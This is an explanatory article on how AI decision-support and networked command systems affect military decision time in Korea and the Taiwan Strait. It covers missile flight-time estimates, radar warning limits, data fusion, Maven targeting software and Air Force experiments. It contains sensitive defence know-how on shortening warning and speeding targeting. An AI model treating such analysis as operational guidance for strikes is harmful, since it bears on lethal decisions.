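# How AI-Assisted Command and Control Shortens Decision Time in Korea and the Taiwan Strait

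## What does it mean for AI to shorten a military decision?

Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes it as how the US Department of Defense makes operational decisions. AI-assisted command and control adds software that identifies objects in images and signals, matches reports from different sensors and suggests what to do next.

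Armed forces want such software mainly for speed. Each US service traditionally built its own tactical network, so an Army network could not work with a Navy one. Joint All Domain Command and Control, a US defence concept, would connect all the services' sensors in a single network. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* reports that officials justify the concept by arguing that commanders in future wars may have hours, minutes or even seconds to make decisions that take several days under the current process.

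Missiles cross the Korean border or the Taiwan Strait within minutes, so fast decisions matter more there than in most places. Shortening a decision can mean that machines finish the preparatory work faster, that the person deciding has less time to think, or both.

### One warning, from radar to order

A country that fears a missile attack by its neighbour might see in satellite pictures that the neighbour's launch vehicles have left their garages. It would then have strategic warning, which is a set of signs, hours to weeks ahead, that an attack may come. The meaning of such signs is rarely clear. China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that governments could read these exercises as political signalling,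 coercion, deterrence or preparation for war.

Before dawn on Thursday a radar picks up something climbing from behind a ridge, and an infrared satellite registers a hot exhaust plume. This is tactical warning, the detection of an attack already launched, and it starts the clock. (US military usage is looser. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Its definition of strategic warning stretches from minutes to more than days before hostilities.)

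The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out, from the missile's heading and location, whether it threatens anyone the operators protect. Notification means telling command centres what happened, where and when.

All of this involves data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of the same objects. The hard part is knowing which reports describe the same object. If a radar tracks a missile and a satellite detects its plume, a commander may see two missiles until someone matches the reports. Strategic Command uses the term "double release" for a related mistake, in which one station reports a single missile under two track numbers.

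How thoroughly a warning must be checked depends on what is at stake. For an attack on the United States itself, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, says that two independent sources using different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, must confirm the event. Hayes explains that theatre commanders accept more false reports in return for the fastest possible warning because short-range missiles leave so little time. The 2011 instruction lists detachments in South Korea and Japan that process satellite data on the spot for this kind of warning. In peacetime their operators must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may cut that to one. Some of the time an army saves therefore comes from dropping a check rather than from better machines.

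In the Thursday scenario, staff estimate what kind of missile it is, where it will land and whether more are coming. A decision-support system, which is software that ranks, summarises or recommends but leaves the choice to a person, shows options on a screen, such as which battery has the best shot or which launcher is within range. The US military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and detects and tracks objects, is a working example. A duty officer calls a general, the general calls the president, the president gives an order, and a crew checks that the order is genuine and carries it out.

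If the order is to destroy the launcher, staff work through the targeting cycle of finding, identifying, choosing and striking a target, then assessing the result. American officers often call this a kill chain. South Korea calls its plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch the Kill Chain. The process need not follow a fixed order. Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders with time to spare would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, and that they can always choose to wait.

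### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for a person to judge after everything else has taken its share:

D = F − (d + a + c + e)

The time left to decide is the missile's flight time (F) minus the time it takes to detect the missile (d), assess it (a), inform the person who decides (c) and carry out the order (e).

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch against the United States. The missile's flight would be much longer than any in Korea or the Taiwan Strait, but the timeline shows how to calculate the time left for a decision.

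| Term | What happens | Minutes after launch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | A satellite detects the plume and transmits the data | 0–1 | 1 |
| a | Warning teams report how confident they are | 1–4 | 3 |
| c | Officers reach the president and advisers, then brief them | 4–10 | 6 |
| D | The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| e | The president's identity check, the order, the crews' checks, the launch | 17–27 | 10 |

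The first warheads explode 27 to 30 minutes after launch. Taking the lower figure, 27 − (1 + 3 + 6 + 10) leaves 7 minutes for the decision. War on the Rocks subtracts a five-minute launch sequence from thirty minutes of warning and gets 25 minutes, but those 25 also have to cover detection, assessment and communication. Even seven minutes may be an overestimate. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minute, when the president is already deliberating. A president who waited for that second confirmation could have two minutes left to decide.

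A minute saved on any of the four steps adds a minute for judgement, provided that the flight time, F, stays the same and nobody uses the minute for something else. A shorter flight reduces the decision time, D, by the same amount. If F were halved in this example and the steps took as long as before, D would be minus six and a half minutes, so the warheads would land before the order could take effect, even if the president decided instantly. A country under that kind of threat has to speed up the steps, run them in parallel or skip some. It can also settle part of its response beforehand, for example through delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons if an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off.

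### Three decisions with different clocks

The formula assumes that something must happen before the missile lands, which is often not the case. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already begun to explode, because the submarines at sea do not need to hurry. How long a leader has therefore depends on the decision.

The decision to fire an interceptor has the shortest deadline. The interceptor must hit the missile in the air, so it has to be launched before the end of F. A battery crew usually makes the decision, following rules that senior commanders set earlier. A mistaken launch wastes an interceptor, which is tolerable unless the target is an airliner.

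When the target is a launcher that has not yet fired, the time the launcher stays where the attacker can find it replaces the flight time F. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its nuclear-armed launchers out of garrison to dispersed sites, where they would be much harder to hit. American leaders might then think they had little time left to strike, even though nobody had attacked. Faster targeting helps most in this case, but the harm from an error is also greatest relative to the strength of the evidence, because the strike rests on strategic warning alone and may start the war it was meant to prevent. Pre-emption means striking because one believes the other side is about to strike.

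The time a leader has to decide whether to retaliate, or to use nuclear weapons at all, can vary widely. Chambers and colleagues distinguish windows of hours or a few days from "highly constrained" ones of a few minutes. A leader has only minutes when an attack threatens to destroy the weapons, or the means of ordering their use, before the leader can act. A state whose forces and communications would survive the attack can wait longer.

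Analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching within minutes. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, calls launch on warning infeasible and unsafe because neither the warning system nor the command system is dependable enough. Chambers and colleagues would keep it. They argue that an enemy who knows a president could launch at once cannot count on destroying American missiles in their silos, and they think a massive launch on a false alarm is extremely unlikely. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario into the warning system, and in 1980 a computer chip failed, but both times officers recognised the error before the president had to make a decision. Chambers and colleagues worry more about a confused decision in the middle of a real war, and they count acting too late as a miscalculation too.

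That record is less comforting for a crisis than for peacetime. One check that Chambers and colleagues describe is whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and it would make sense during a confrontation over Taiwan or Korea.

### What machines may already do alone

Today's AI systems mostly recommend, and people approve. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in a Bloomberg report, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. According to the same report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April and now foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

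Some air defence weapons were automated long ago. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts weapons that work under an operator's supervision and defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In these cases D is close to zero. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

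Whether a weapon recommends an attack or carries it out is partly a matter of choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that Anduril markets as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. A government under pressure could drop that requirement without buying a new weapon. Even if it kept the requirement, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, could remove most of the requirement's value.

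### Two theatres and one dispute

Speed is dangerous when it combines with a reason to go first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. The first-mover incentive is how much better a side expects to do by striking first than by being struck first. If the incentive is large on both sides, each has to worry that the other will act on it, and Blair calls such fear of pre-emptive attack the textbook definition of crisis instability. AI can worsen this instability without changing either side's decision time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that software that can keep track of a state's mobile launchers and submarines would make that state doubt its forces could survive a first strike, and so tempt it to use them early.

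North Korea faces South Korea and its ally, the United States, across a border where fighting stopped in 1953 without a peace treaty. Kim Jong Un commands the North's forces. In wartime, a combined command led by an American general with a South Korean deputy would direct the allied forces, and Seoul and Washington have long been working towards putting a South Korean in the top post. North Korea has nuclear weapons and a doctrine that permits their pre-emptive use in defined circumstances, as the defence scholar Salma Malik notes in The Korea Times. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones, which only the US president can release.

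China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, and has refused to rule out taking it by force. China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and Taiwan's answer to its president. The United States arms Taiwan but has no treaty obligation to defend it, and has traditionally left open whether it would fight. If it did, American forces would come under US Indo-Pacific Command, with no combined command like the one in Korea to join them to Taiwan's. China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and Taiwan does not.

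Analysts disagree over how faster machines would affect decisions in Korea and the Taiwan Strait. Chambers and colleagues reason that the sooner officials correctly identify a threat, the longer they have to develop options and consult. RSIS accepts that faster warning may help but doubts that understanding speeds up along with it. Software can flag a troop movement in seconds, but leaders must still work out its purpose. Meanwhile, they may feel obliged to do something visible, such as deploying forces or adding surveillance, which the other side may interpret as preparation for an attack. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, grants that AI could improve early warning but expects the risks of much faster nuclear timelines to outweigh the gains. All of them argue from how the process works, without measurements of real crises. They disagree mainly about how the time saved would be used.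 Leaders could use it to think, or commanders could use it to act sooner. The adversary's machines are also getting faster, which may cancel out the time saved.

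## How many minutes does a missile leave for a decision in Korea and the Taiwan Strait?

A missile's flight time limits how much decision time faster detection, assessment and communication can provide. If the flight lasts four minutes, even a perfect network gives the decision-maker at most four minutes. Basic physics is enough to estimate this limit over the distances in Korea and the Taiwan Strait.

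### Flight time on the most efficient path

A short-range ballistic missile burns its engine for roughly a minute and then coasts like a thrown stone. For a given speed v it travels farthest if it leaves at 45 degrees, and the distance is then R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At that angle its upward speed is v/√2. Gravity needs v/(√2 × g) seconds to stop the climb and the same again to bring the missile down, which adds up to √2 × v/g. Substituting √(R × g) for v gives the flight time:

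t = √(2R/g)

Flight time grows with the square root of range, so a missile that goes four times as far takes only twice as long. A launcher deep inside North Korea therefore gives Seoul less extra time than its distance would suggest.

The formula leaves out air resistance and the engine burn, when the missile is still gathering speed. Ahn and Kwon (2013) included both in *Analysis of the Flight Trajectory Characteristics of Ballistic Missiles*, which simulated missiles modelled on North Korea's Scud-B, Scud-C and Nodong.

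| Distance (km) | Formula (minutes) | Simulation with engine burn and drag (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | – |
| 200 | 3.4 | – |
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 600 | 5.8 | – |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The simulated flights last 70 to 80 seconds longer than the formula gives, which is close to the engines' burn time of 64 to 70 seconds. The 300-kilometre missile has covered only 18 kilometres when its engine cuts out, so almost all of the burn time adds to the formula's flight time. Adding the burn time to the formula's result gives a fair quick estimate.

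Published estimates fit this rule. Associated Press' *Missile Defence 101* (2017), using figures from the missile analysts David Wright and Markus Schiller, gives flight times of up to six minutes to Seoul, 10 to 11 to Tokyo and about 15 to Guam. The six minutes to Seoul, less about a minute of engine burn, matches a launch about 400 kilometres away, near the Chinese border. For the roughly 1,300 kilometres from Pyongyang to Tokyo, the rule gives just under ten minutes. U.S. Pacific Command (2017) tracked a short-range missile that North Korea fired from near Wonsan in May 2017 for six minutes before it fell into the sea.

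A South Korean newspaper editorial, *Not prepared for North Korea's provocations*, puts a missile's flight time to Seoul at two minutes. Ignoring the engine burn, the formula gives a range of about 70 kilometres for that time, so the estimate applies to a launcher just behind the border.

The Associated Press range for Seoul begins at zero because of artillery. North Korea has guns dug in just north of the Demilitarized Zone, and the first shells could land with essentially no warning. A rocket crossing 50 kilometres takes more than a minute and a half, but nobody can do much in that time, and the Patriot batteries around Seoul cannot stop shells. Any decision that could reduce the damage from artillery has to come before the guns fire.

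An attacker can also choose a longer flight. When Ahn and Kwon steepened the launch of their 1,000-kilometre missile so that it landed at half its full range, the flight lengthened from 8.7 minutes to 10.7. This gives the defender more time, but the missile is harder to intercept because it falls almost vertically and presents a smaller target to radar.

### Flattened paths

One of North Korea's newer missiles, the solid-fuel Hwasong-11A, which the United States calls the KN-23, flies a depressed trajectory, a path much lower than the most efficient one. *Preliminary Analysis* (Lewis 2019), one of the first studies of the missile, lists a shorter flight among the advantages of this path.

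The height of the path fixes the time. Anything that falls freely from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground, and it took equally long to climb there, so

t = 2 × √(2h/g)

This formula does not include the distance covered. On the most efficient path, the missile peaks at a quarter of its range, and substituting h = R/4 gives √(2R/g) again.

Two North Korean tests in July 2019 show how a flatter path shortens a missile's flight. According to 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea’s KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM*, published in March 2026, one missile flew 430 kilometres and rose no higher than 50. On the most efficient path, it would have peaked at about 108 kilometres and taken 4.9 minutes. With a 50-kilometre peak, the flight takes 3.4 minutes, the time an ordinary missile needs to fly 200 kilometres. The flatter path leaves the defender a minute and a half less to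 respond.

The price is speed. To cover 430 kilometres on that low path, the missile must be about 14 per cent faster when its engine stops, so it either carries less or cannot go as far as it otherwise would. It also spends more of the flight in air thick enough to slow it, which makes 3.4 minutes a lower limit. The engine burn adds something too, though less than for a Scud. Lewis estimated a burn of 36 seconds, and on that figure the real flight would last about four minutes. (The missile has since turned out to be larger than Lewis assumed, so the burn may differ.)

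A North Korean test in October 2022 allows a rough check of the formula. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that two missiles flew 230 kilometres at a height of about 24 kilometres and a speed of Mach 5 (Yoo, *North Korea's Short-Range Ballistic Missile Flies 230 km*). The formula gives a flight time of 2.3 minutes. Mach 5 at that height is about 1.5 kilometres a second, and at that constant speed the flight would take 2.6 minutes.

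Strategists worried about flattened missile paths long before North Korea could use them. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, studied submarine-launched missiles on these paths and noted that their flight times would be comparable to the time bombers need to escape their bases and land-based missiles need to launch. This is dangerous because a force that cannot get away in time has a reason to launch early. In Korea the distances are short enough that even missiles on ordinary paths create this problem.

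### Rockets, gliders and aircraft across the Strait

The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide, so a missile fired from the Chinese shore at the nearest part of Taiwan would take 3.2 minutes by the formula. Many of China's launchers are farther back. *中國大陸火箭軍常規及高超音速飛彈複合式攻擊對臺影響* (陳 and 林, 2025), a study by two Taiwanese army officers of how China would combine ordinary and hypersonic missiles, lists brigades with short-range missiles at Shangrao and Jinhua, each roughly 500 kilometres from Taipei. A missile fired at Taipei from either place would take six to seven minutes.

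That may explain the best-known Taiwanese figure. Rappler's *Taiwan deploys advanced early warning radar* quotes an air force general as saying that the long-range radar on Leshan, a mountain in the north of the island, can give more than six minutes' warning of a surprise attack. FAS's *A Dossier on the Pave Paws Radar Installation on Leshan, Taiwan* (2013) dates the statement to February 2013. Six minutes of warning plus up to a minute for detection fits a missile fired from 500 or 600 kilometres away, but not one fired from the coast, and China has launched from there. Using a Chinese video of the August 2022 exercises, 陳 and 林 place one launch site on a concrete pad outside the gate of a base at Ningde, about 270 kilometres from Taipei. A missile from Ningde would arrive in roughly five minutes.

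Rocket artillery used to be a short-range weapon, but China's PCH-191 launcher can fire a missile with a 480-kilogram payload about 500 kilometres, according to the Stimson Center's *Runway Trap*, a study of how long Chinese strikes could ground Taiwan's fighters. These missiles take as long to arrive as any ballistic missile fired over the same distance, but China can fire more of them. Stimson estimates that the rockets cost $100,000 to $600,000 each, compared with $1 million to $2 million for a short-range ballistic missile, and counts four brigades near Taiwan with 12 launchers each. The people assessing the attack must therefore sort out many more objects in the same few minutes.

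The DF-17's rocket boosts a glide vehicle to high speed, then releases it to fly a long, shallow path through the upper atmosphere. TWZ's *China's Growing Regional Ballistic Missile Arsenal* estimates that the weapon could cover its full range of about 2,000 kilometres in roughly a dozen minutes. In a 2017 test that 陳 and 林 list, it flew 1,400 kilometres in 11 minutes. An ordinary ballistic missile would fly that distance in about ten minutes, so the hypersonic DF-17 is no quicker.

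The glider shortens the warning because it flies at about 60 kilometres, where the Earth's curve hides it from a distant radar. An ordinary missile of the same range peaks at about 350 kilometres and stays in view for most of its flight. 陳 and 林 give a formula for the distance at which the Leshan radar, whose lowest beam points three degrees above the horizon, can detect a target at a given height. For a target at 60 kilometres, that distance is about 600 kilometres. The glider covers it in five minutes at the two kilometres a second they assume, so an 11-minute flight leaves five minutes of radar warning.

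Satellites can restore some of the lost warning time. They detect the launch, and their infrared sensors can easily track the glider because its skin can exceed 2,000°C at the highest speeds. Taiwan would depend on the United States for that data. 陳 and 林 also expect China to aim the first DF-17s at Taiwan's radars, which would give Taiwan even less warning of the missiles that followed.

Aircraft are slower than missiles but can start much closer to their targets. In 2024 two Chinese fighters came within 76 kilometres of Keelung, a port on Taiwan's northern coast. Chang Yen-ting, a retired air force lieutenant general, told the Taipei Times that a fighter could reach the Presidential Office from there in four or five minutes, while Taiwanese jets need at least six to take off and intercept. The defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that surveillance exists to prevent this,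 but accepted that the flight would take three to five minutes if nobody stopped the aircraft. South Korea's air operations centre at Osan tries to get jets moving in as little as two minutes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Inside South Korea’s secretive air defence hub*.

Taiwan's forces can watch a fighter, unlike a missile, for an hour before it turns towards Taipei, and its pilot can turn back. The four or five minutes for a decision start with a manoeuvre that at first looks like a routine patrol.

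### What remains for the decision

The best published figures for Korea cover detection, the d in the formula for the decision window. Yang reports in *What is the Source of Shared Information* that the South Korean military typically detects a launch within 30 seconds to a minute and shares warning data with the United States and Japan around the clock through automated systems.

Sources disagree about whether flattened paths delay detection, but both sides can be right because the effect depends on the radar's distance from the launch. According to the 2026 analysis, these paths keep a missile below a radar's horizon for longer. An earlier technical article, 38 North's *North Korea's Short-Range Ballistic Missiles*, calculated that a powerful American radar 250 kilometres from the launch could in principle detect a KN-23 about 12 seconds after launch, when the missile had climbed three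 kilometres, and would detect a Scud no sooner. At 500 kilometres, the same radar could not detect the missile until it had climbed to about 12 kilometres, or about 44 if hills forced the beam upwards. Yang adds that South Korean radar sometimes loses missiles that pull up late in flight, and that American satellites then help to fill the gap.

No government publishes how long the other steps take in these cases. The table assumes one minute to assess the attack, two to reach and brief the leader, and one to carry out the order. These assumptions favor the defender because they allow a third of the time that Blair gives American officers for assessment and for briefing the president, and a tenth of the time for execution. The table uses South Korea's detection time for Taiwan.

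| Minutes | Korea: Hwasong-11A, 430 km on a flattened path | Taiwan: short-range missile from Ningde to Taipei, 270 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time (F) | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Detect (d) | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Assess (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Reach and brief the leader (c) | 2 | 2 |
| Carry out the order (e) | 1 | 1 |
| **Left for the leader (D)** | **−1.0 to −0.5** | **0.1 to 0.6** |
| Left for a battery crew with standing orders (c = 0) | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

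In the Korean case, the missile lands before a president's order could take effect, even if the president agreed instantly. In the Taiwanese case, the president has between six and 36 seconds to decide. Even if software reduced assessment time to zero, the Korean president would have at most half a minute. *On the defensive*, an older South China Morning Post article from when Taiwan's radar was still on order, similarly found that once the defenders had confirmed an attack, they would have about enough time to telephone the president.

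A leader in Tokyo, farther from the launch site, would have more than five minutes to decide, assuming the same steps and a flight of ten and a half minutes.

A real alert in May 2023 was slower than these figures. According to the editorial quoted above, North Korea launched a rocket at 6:27 a.m., the South Korean military detected it at 6:29, Seoul's sirens sounded at 6:32 and the emergency text message went out at 6:41. The rocket was not a missile aimed at the city, and a public alarm serves a different purpose from a military one. Still, detection alone took two minutes, twice as long as the slower of Yang's figures. Using that detection time would lower the Korean result in the table to minus two minutes.

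Forces that would survive the attack can retaliate later, so no one has to hand the decision to retaliate to a machine because of the short warning time. The decision to intercept, however, is left to the battery crews.

### An impact point that changes late

The crew cannot count on having the full minute or two, because a missile defence predicts where each missile will land and saves its interceptors for those that threaten something it protects. After China's launches in August 2022, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2022) explained that missile defences work from calculated landing points, and that its own forces had predicted the missiles would land in the waters east of the island.

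Radar can predict the path of a missile that only coasts soon after its engine stops, because gravity determines the rest of the flight. Each further reading narrows the error. Early predictions are unreliable for a missile that can manoeuvre. The Hwasong-11A stays low enough in the atmosphere to steer with its tail fins, so it can pull up, extend its flight, dive or turn.

In the two July 2019 tests, both missiles peaked at 50 kilometres, but one flew 430 kilometres and the other 690. In 38 North's simulation, they follow the same low path at first, then one uses lift to climb again and glide farther. An operator who saw only the shared part of the path could not have known which of two places 260 kilometres apart was the target.

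Sideways turns are worse. In one run of the same simulation, a missile turns to hit a point 175 kilometres to the side of its original path, and in another it turns back on itself. A Patriot crew might judge that a missile will land outside its area, hold fire to save interceptors, and then have too little time to react when the missile turns towards it.

Manoeuvres slow the missile. At the end of a September 2021 flight with two such climbs, it would have been barely supersonic, and so easier for a ready crew to hit. But the defender has to be ready everywhere. In the formula, the assessment step no longer ends after a minute. It continues into the time set aside for the decision and may finish after the last moment to fire.

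Even with several spare minutes, a leader would not learn whether some incoming missiles are nuclear, which is the fact that matters most. Radar can show where a missile is going but not what it carries. Lewis thinks the KN-23 may have been designed to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and TWZ reports that American officers suspect the same of the DF-17.

### Warning before the launch

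If a political leader can do nothing useful after the launch, the decisions that need a leader have to come earlier: whether to put crews on alert, disperse aircraft, move the president or open a channel to the other side. That makes strategic warning more important, but solid fuel has been removing some of the signs it depends on.

Older missiles use liquid fuel, which crews pump in shortly before firing. When South Korea first discussed its Kill Chain in 2010, planners assumed that most of the North's missiles used liquid fuel and needed up to 40 minutes to fuel and launch, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s risky ‘Kill Chain’ plans to counter North Korea nuclear threat*. Solid-fuel missiles leave the factory already fueled. The analyst Lee Il-woo told the newspaper that by 2022 the North could fire a KN-23, a solid-fuel missile, from a mobile launcher in five minutes.

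With a five-minute flight, the old missile left up to 45 minutes between the first visible preparation and impact, while the new one leaves about ten. South Korea's goal of finding and destroying a launcher within 30 minutes was achievable within the old preparation time but is too slow for the new one. Lee's five minutes is one analyst's estimate and covers only the final preparation. Before that, the launcher must leave its tunnel or shed and drive to a launch position, and a satellite or drone might detect it on the way.

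China's DF-11 and DF-15 missiles have always used solid fuel, so Taiwan has faced it for decades. The change there is that the launchers now need to move very little. 陳 and 林 note that brigades can fire from pads beside their own barracks, so an observer who cannot follow vehicles inside the fence will struggle to predict a launch. They recommend mapping the pads in advance and using image-recognition software to check satellite pictures of them.

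A large attack is harder to hide than a single launch. 陳 and 林 estimate that the five conventional brigades facing Taiwan have about 580 missiles and would use them up within a day, or within eight hours if Taiwan flew its fighters from shorter strips of runway. To keep firing, China would have to stock missiles at the launch sites beforehand, over an area of at least 5.5 square kilometres for one brigade and along one or two main roads, and this activity would be visible. An attack without warning is therefore most plausible as a small opening strike, which also gives leaders the least information to act on.

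The greater difficulty in the Strait is that signs of a possible attack are there all the time. In *2024年中共「一體化聯合火力打擊」之研究*, an analysis of Chinese missile tests, 謝, 陳 and 莊 (2025), three current and former Taiwanese officers, warn that an exercise could turn into a war. They write that outsiders may notice nothing unusual until the first missile is launched, so the intelligence that counts is on movements, assembly and launch preparations, but an exercise requires the same movements.

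In June 2026 Taiwan's forces practised for a scenario in which China suddenly turns one of its regular exercises into an attack, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (2026). The defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that the warning time was shrinking and that the military had to verify it could respond immediately. The drills also put more emphasis on testing whether units could still respond under decentralised regional command.

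## Which steps do AI and networks make faster, and by how much?

A defender cannot slow an incoming missile, so extra time for a decision must come from doing the staff work around it faster. AI and networks greatly speed up some of that work and barely affect other parts. They help most in the targeting cycle. Crews who intercept missiles in flight gain less, because weapons such as Patriot already automate most of the crews' steps.

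"AI" here covers several kinds of software. Military decision-support systems date from the 1970s and originally relied on intricate decision trees, according to the survey *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer systems learn patterns from data. Computer-vision models pick out objects in pictures, other models sort radar or radio signals, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and draft options.

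### Finding and identifying a target

Drones and satellites collect far more pictures than people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

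In the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, computer-vision models first put a yellow box around each possible target in a satellite image or live video, and an analyst then accepts or rejects the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September 2026 that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes with targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Faster delivery of the images probably accounts for part of that gain.

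Early versions of Project Maven's software slowed people down. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the programme, described its first trial in Somalia. The software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered, and it marked nearly everything. Analysts soon stopped using it. After much tuning, it found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Fast detection saves time only if false alarms are rare enough that people keep using the software.

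The next step is data fusion. Before Maven, analysts consulted several unconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, recalled that his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, a team that did not have to collect data could do the same analysis in about a thirtieth of the time. In 2024 the Maven system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources and displayed them on one map.

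Fusion software typically decides whether two reports describe the same object by comparing the distance between them with the sensors' combined error. Suppose a radar can place a truck to within 100 metres and a satellite to within 50. The combined error is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. Reports 150 metres apart could easily describe the same truck, but reports a kilometre apart almost certainly do not. The software also has to allow for movement, since a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute. A computer does this for thousands of pairs at once. But if identical trucks drive 50 metres apart in a column, several matches fit equally well, and a faster computer would not help identify the right one.

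The network matters as much as the AI at this step, because software can only match reports that reach it. In Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), General Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described a tool that gets information into cockpits within two to three seconds. He credited it with saving many aircraft during the war on Iran (Operation Epic Fury). He also said that analysts can now share what they learn from drone video in seconds, which could normally take hours.

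Classification means deciding what a detected object is. A vehicle may be a lorry, a missile launcher or a decoy, and commanders also need to know whose it is and whether they may attack it. Computer vision can partly identify the object. Language models may help with the rest by searching thousands of detections for patterns over time, a former Maven technical chief told Manson. Analysts must still confirm the label, so this step takes at least as long as a person needs to look. Screen design affects how well they can do this. Maven's developers debated whether to mark a person with a box or a filled shape, because a filled shape could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

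### Choosing a weapon and sending the order

Once staff have a confirmed target, Maven lists the available aircraft and other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Stanley said people previously did this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

Software has an advantage in matching weapons to targets because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A staff with ten weapons and ten targets can pair them one-to-one in about 3.6 million ways. A computer can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second, provided that someone has defined "best" and the data on fuel, weather and ammunition are current.

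A shared network gives commanders more weapons to choose from for each target. If an Army radar can pass targets only to one Army battery, a target can escape when that battery is out of range or reloading. Three radars, each linked to its own battery, make three possible pairings. If every radar can pass targets to every battery, there are nine, so a ready weapon is more likely to be close by. The Pentagon has not finished building such a network. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework to guide the work and was not yet tracking progress towards concrete goals.

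A course of action is a plan for using the chosen weapon, including the route, refuelling, jamming of enemy radars and timing. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) divide planning into analysing the mission, developing options, testing them by wargaming, and choosing one. Software can already draft options and could help test them. The whole process depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, and the researchers warn that plans may fail if the forecast is wrong. They say staff normally plan, prepare and execute an operation in order but may overlap these stages when time is short. A shared network makes that easier, because planners can start on a target while analysts are still confirming it.

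In Maven, the user can send the strike order from the same screen and watch the result through the sensors. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can then review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Sending the order was seldom the slow part. Planned air campaigns take much longer because the air tasking cycle takes 72 hours to plan each day's flights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI could shorten this cycle but sees access to data as the main obstacle, since many units keep what planners need in slides and their own spreadsheets.

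Manson counted six points in Maven's decision process where people used to be involved. With the software, computers took over at three and a person moved into a supervisory role at a fourth, but a person still made the final decision to strike. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024.

### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The best public timings come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments. Companies and a military software team had about two weeks to build a tool for one step of battle management. The Air Force then compared battle managers' work in simulated combat with and without such tools.

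In the first sprint, in spring 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked out which actions against an object were possible, permitted and worthwhile, first without the new software and then with it on similar scenarios. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), their average decision time fell to a seventh when they used the software. The software answered more than twice as many problems as the people alone and found three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors.

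Because everyone worked without the software first, some of the sevenfold gain may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the teams start with the software, but Henley doesn't mention that it did.

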